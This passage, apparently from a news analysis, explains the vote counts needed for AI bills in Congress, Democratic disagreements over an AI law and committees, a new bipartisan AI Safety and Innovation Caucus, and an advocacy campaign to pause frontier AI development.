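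If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they would need as many as 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Ending a Senate debate takes 60 votes, so they would need only four Republicans for that. A bill like Lieu's, which has a Republican co-author and an idea the president has praised, could plausibly win those four votes. The Sanders–Casar ban would first have to win over many Democrats.

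Democrats had not agreed on a plan by early December and were divided over whether federal law should replace state law and whether to create new committees on AI. Some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI committee because it would take subjects away from their own committees. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties had taken the smaller step of forming an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system fails, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry and intelligence to find out what happened and advise Congress on a response.

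Outside pressure continued in the first week of December, when a new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, costing at least $1 million, to halt all frontier AI development. The group modeled itself on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argued that a pause would give Congress time to write a good law. However, Congress would first have to pass a law to impose the pause.
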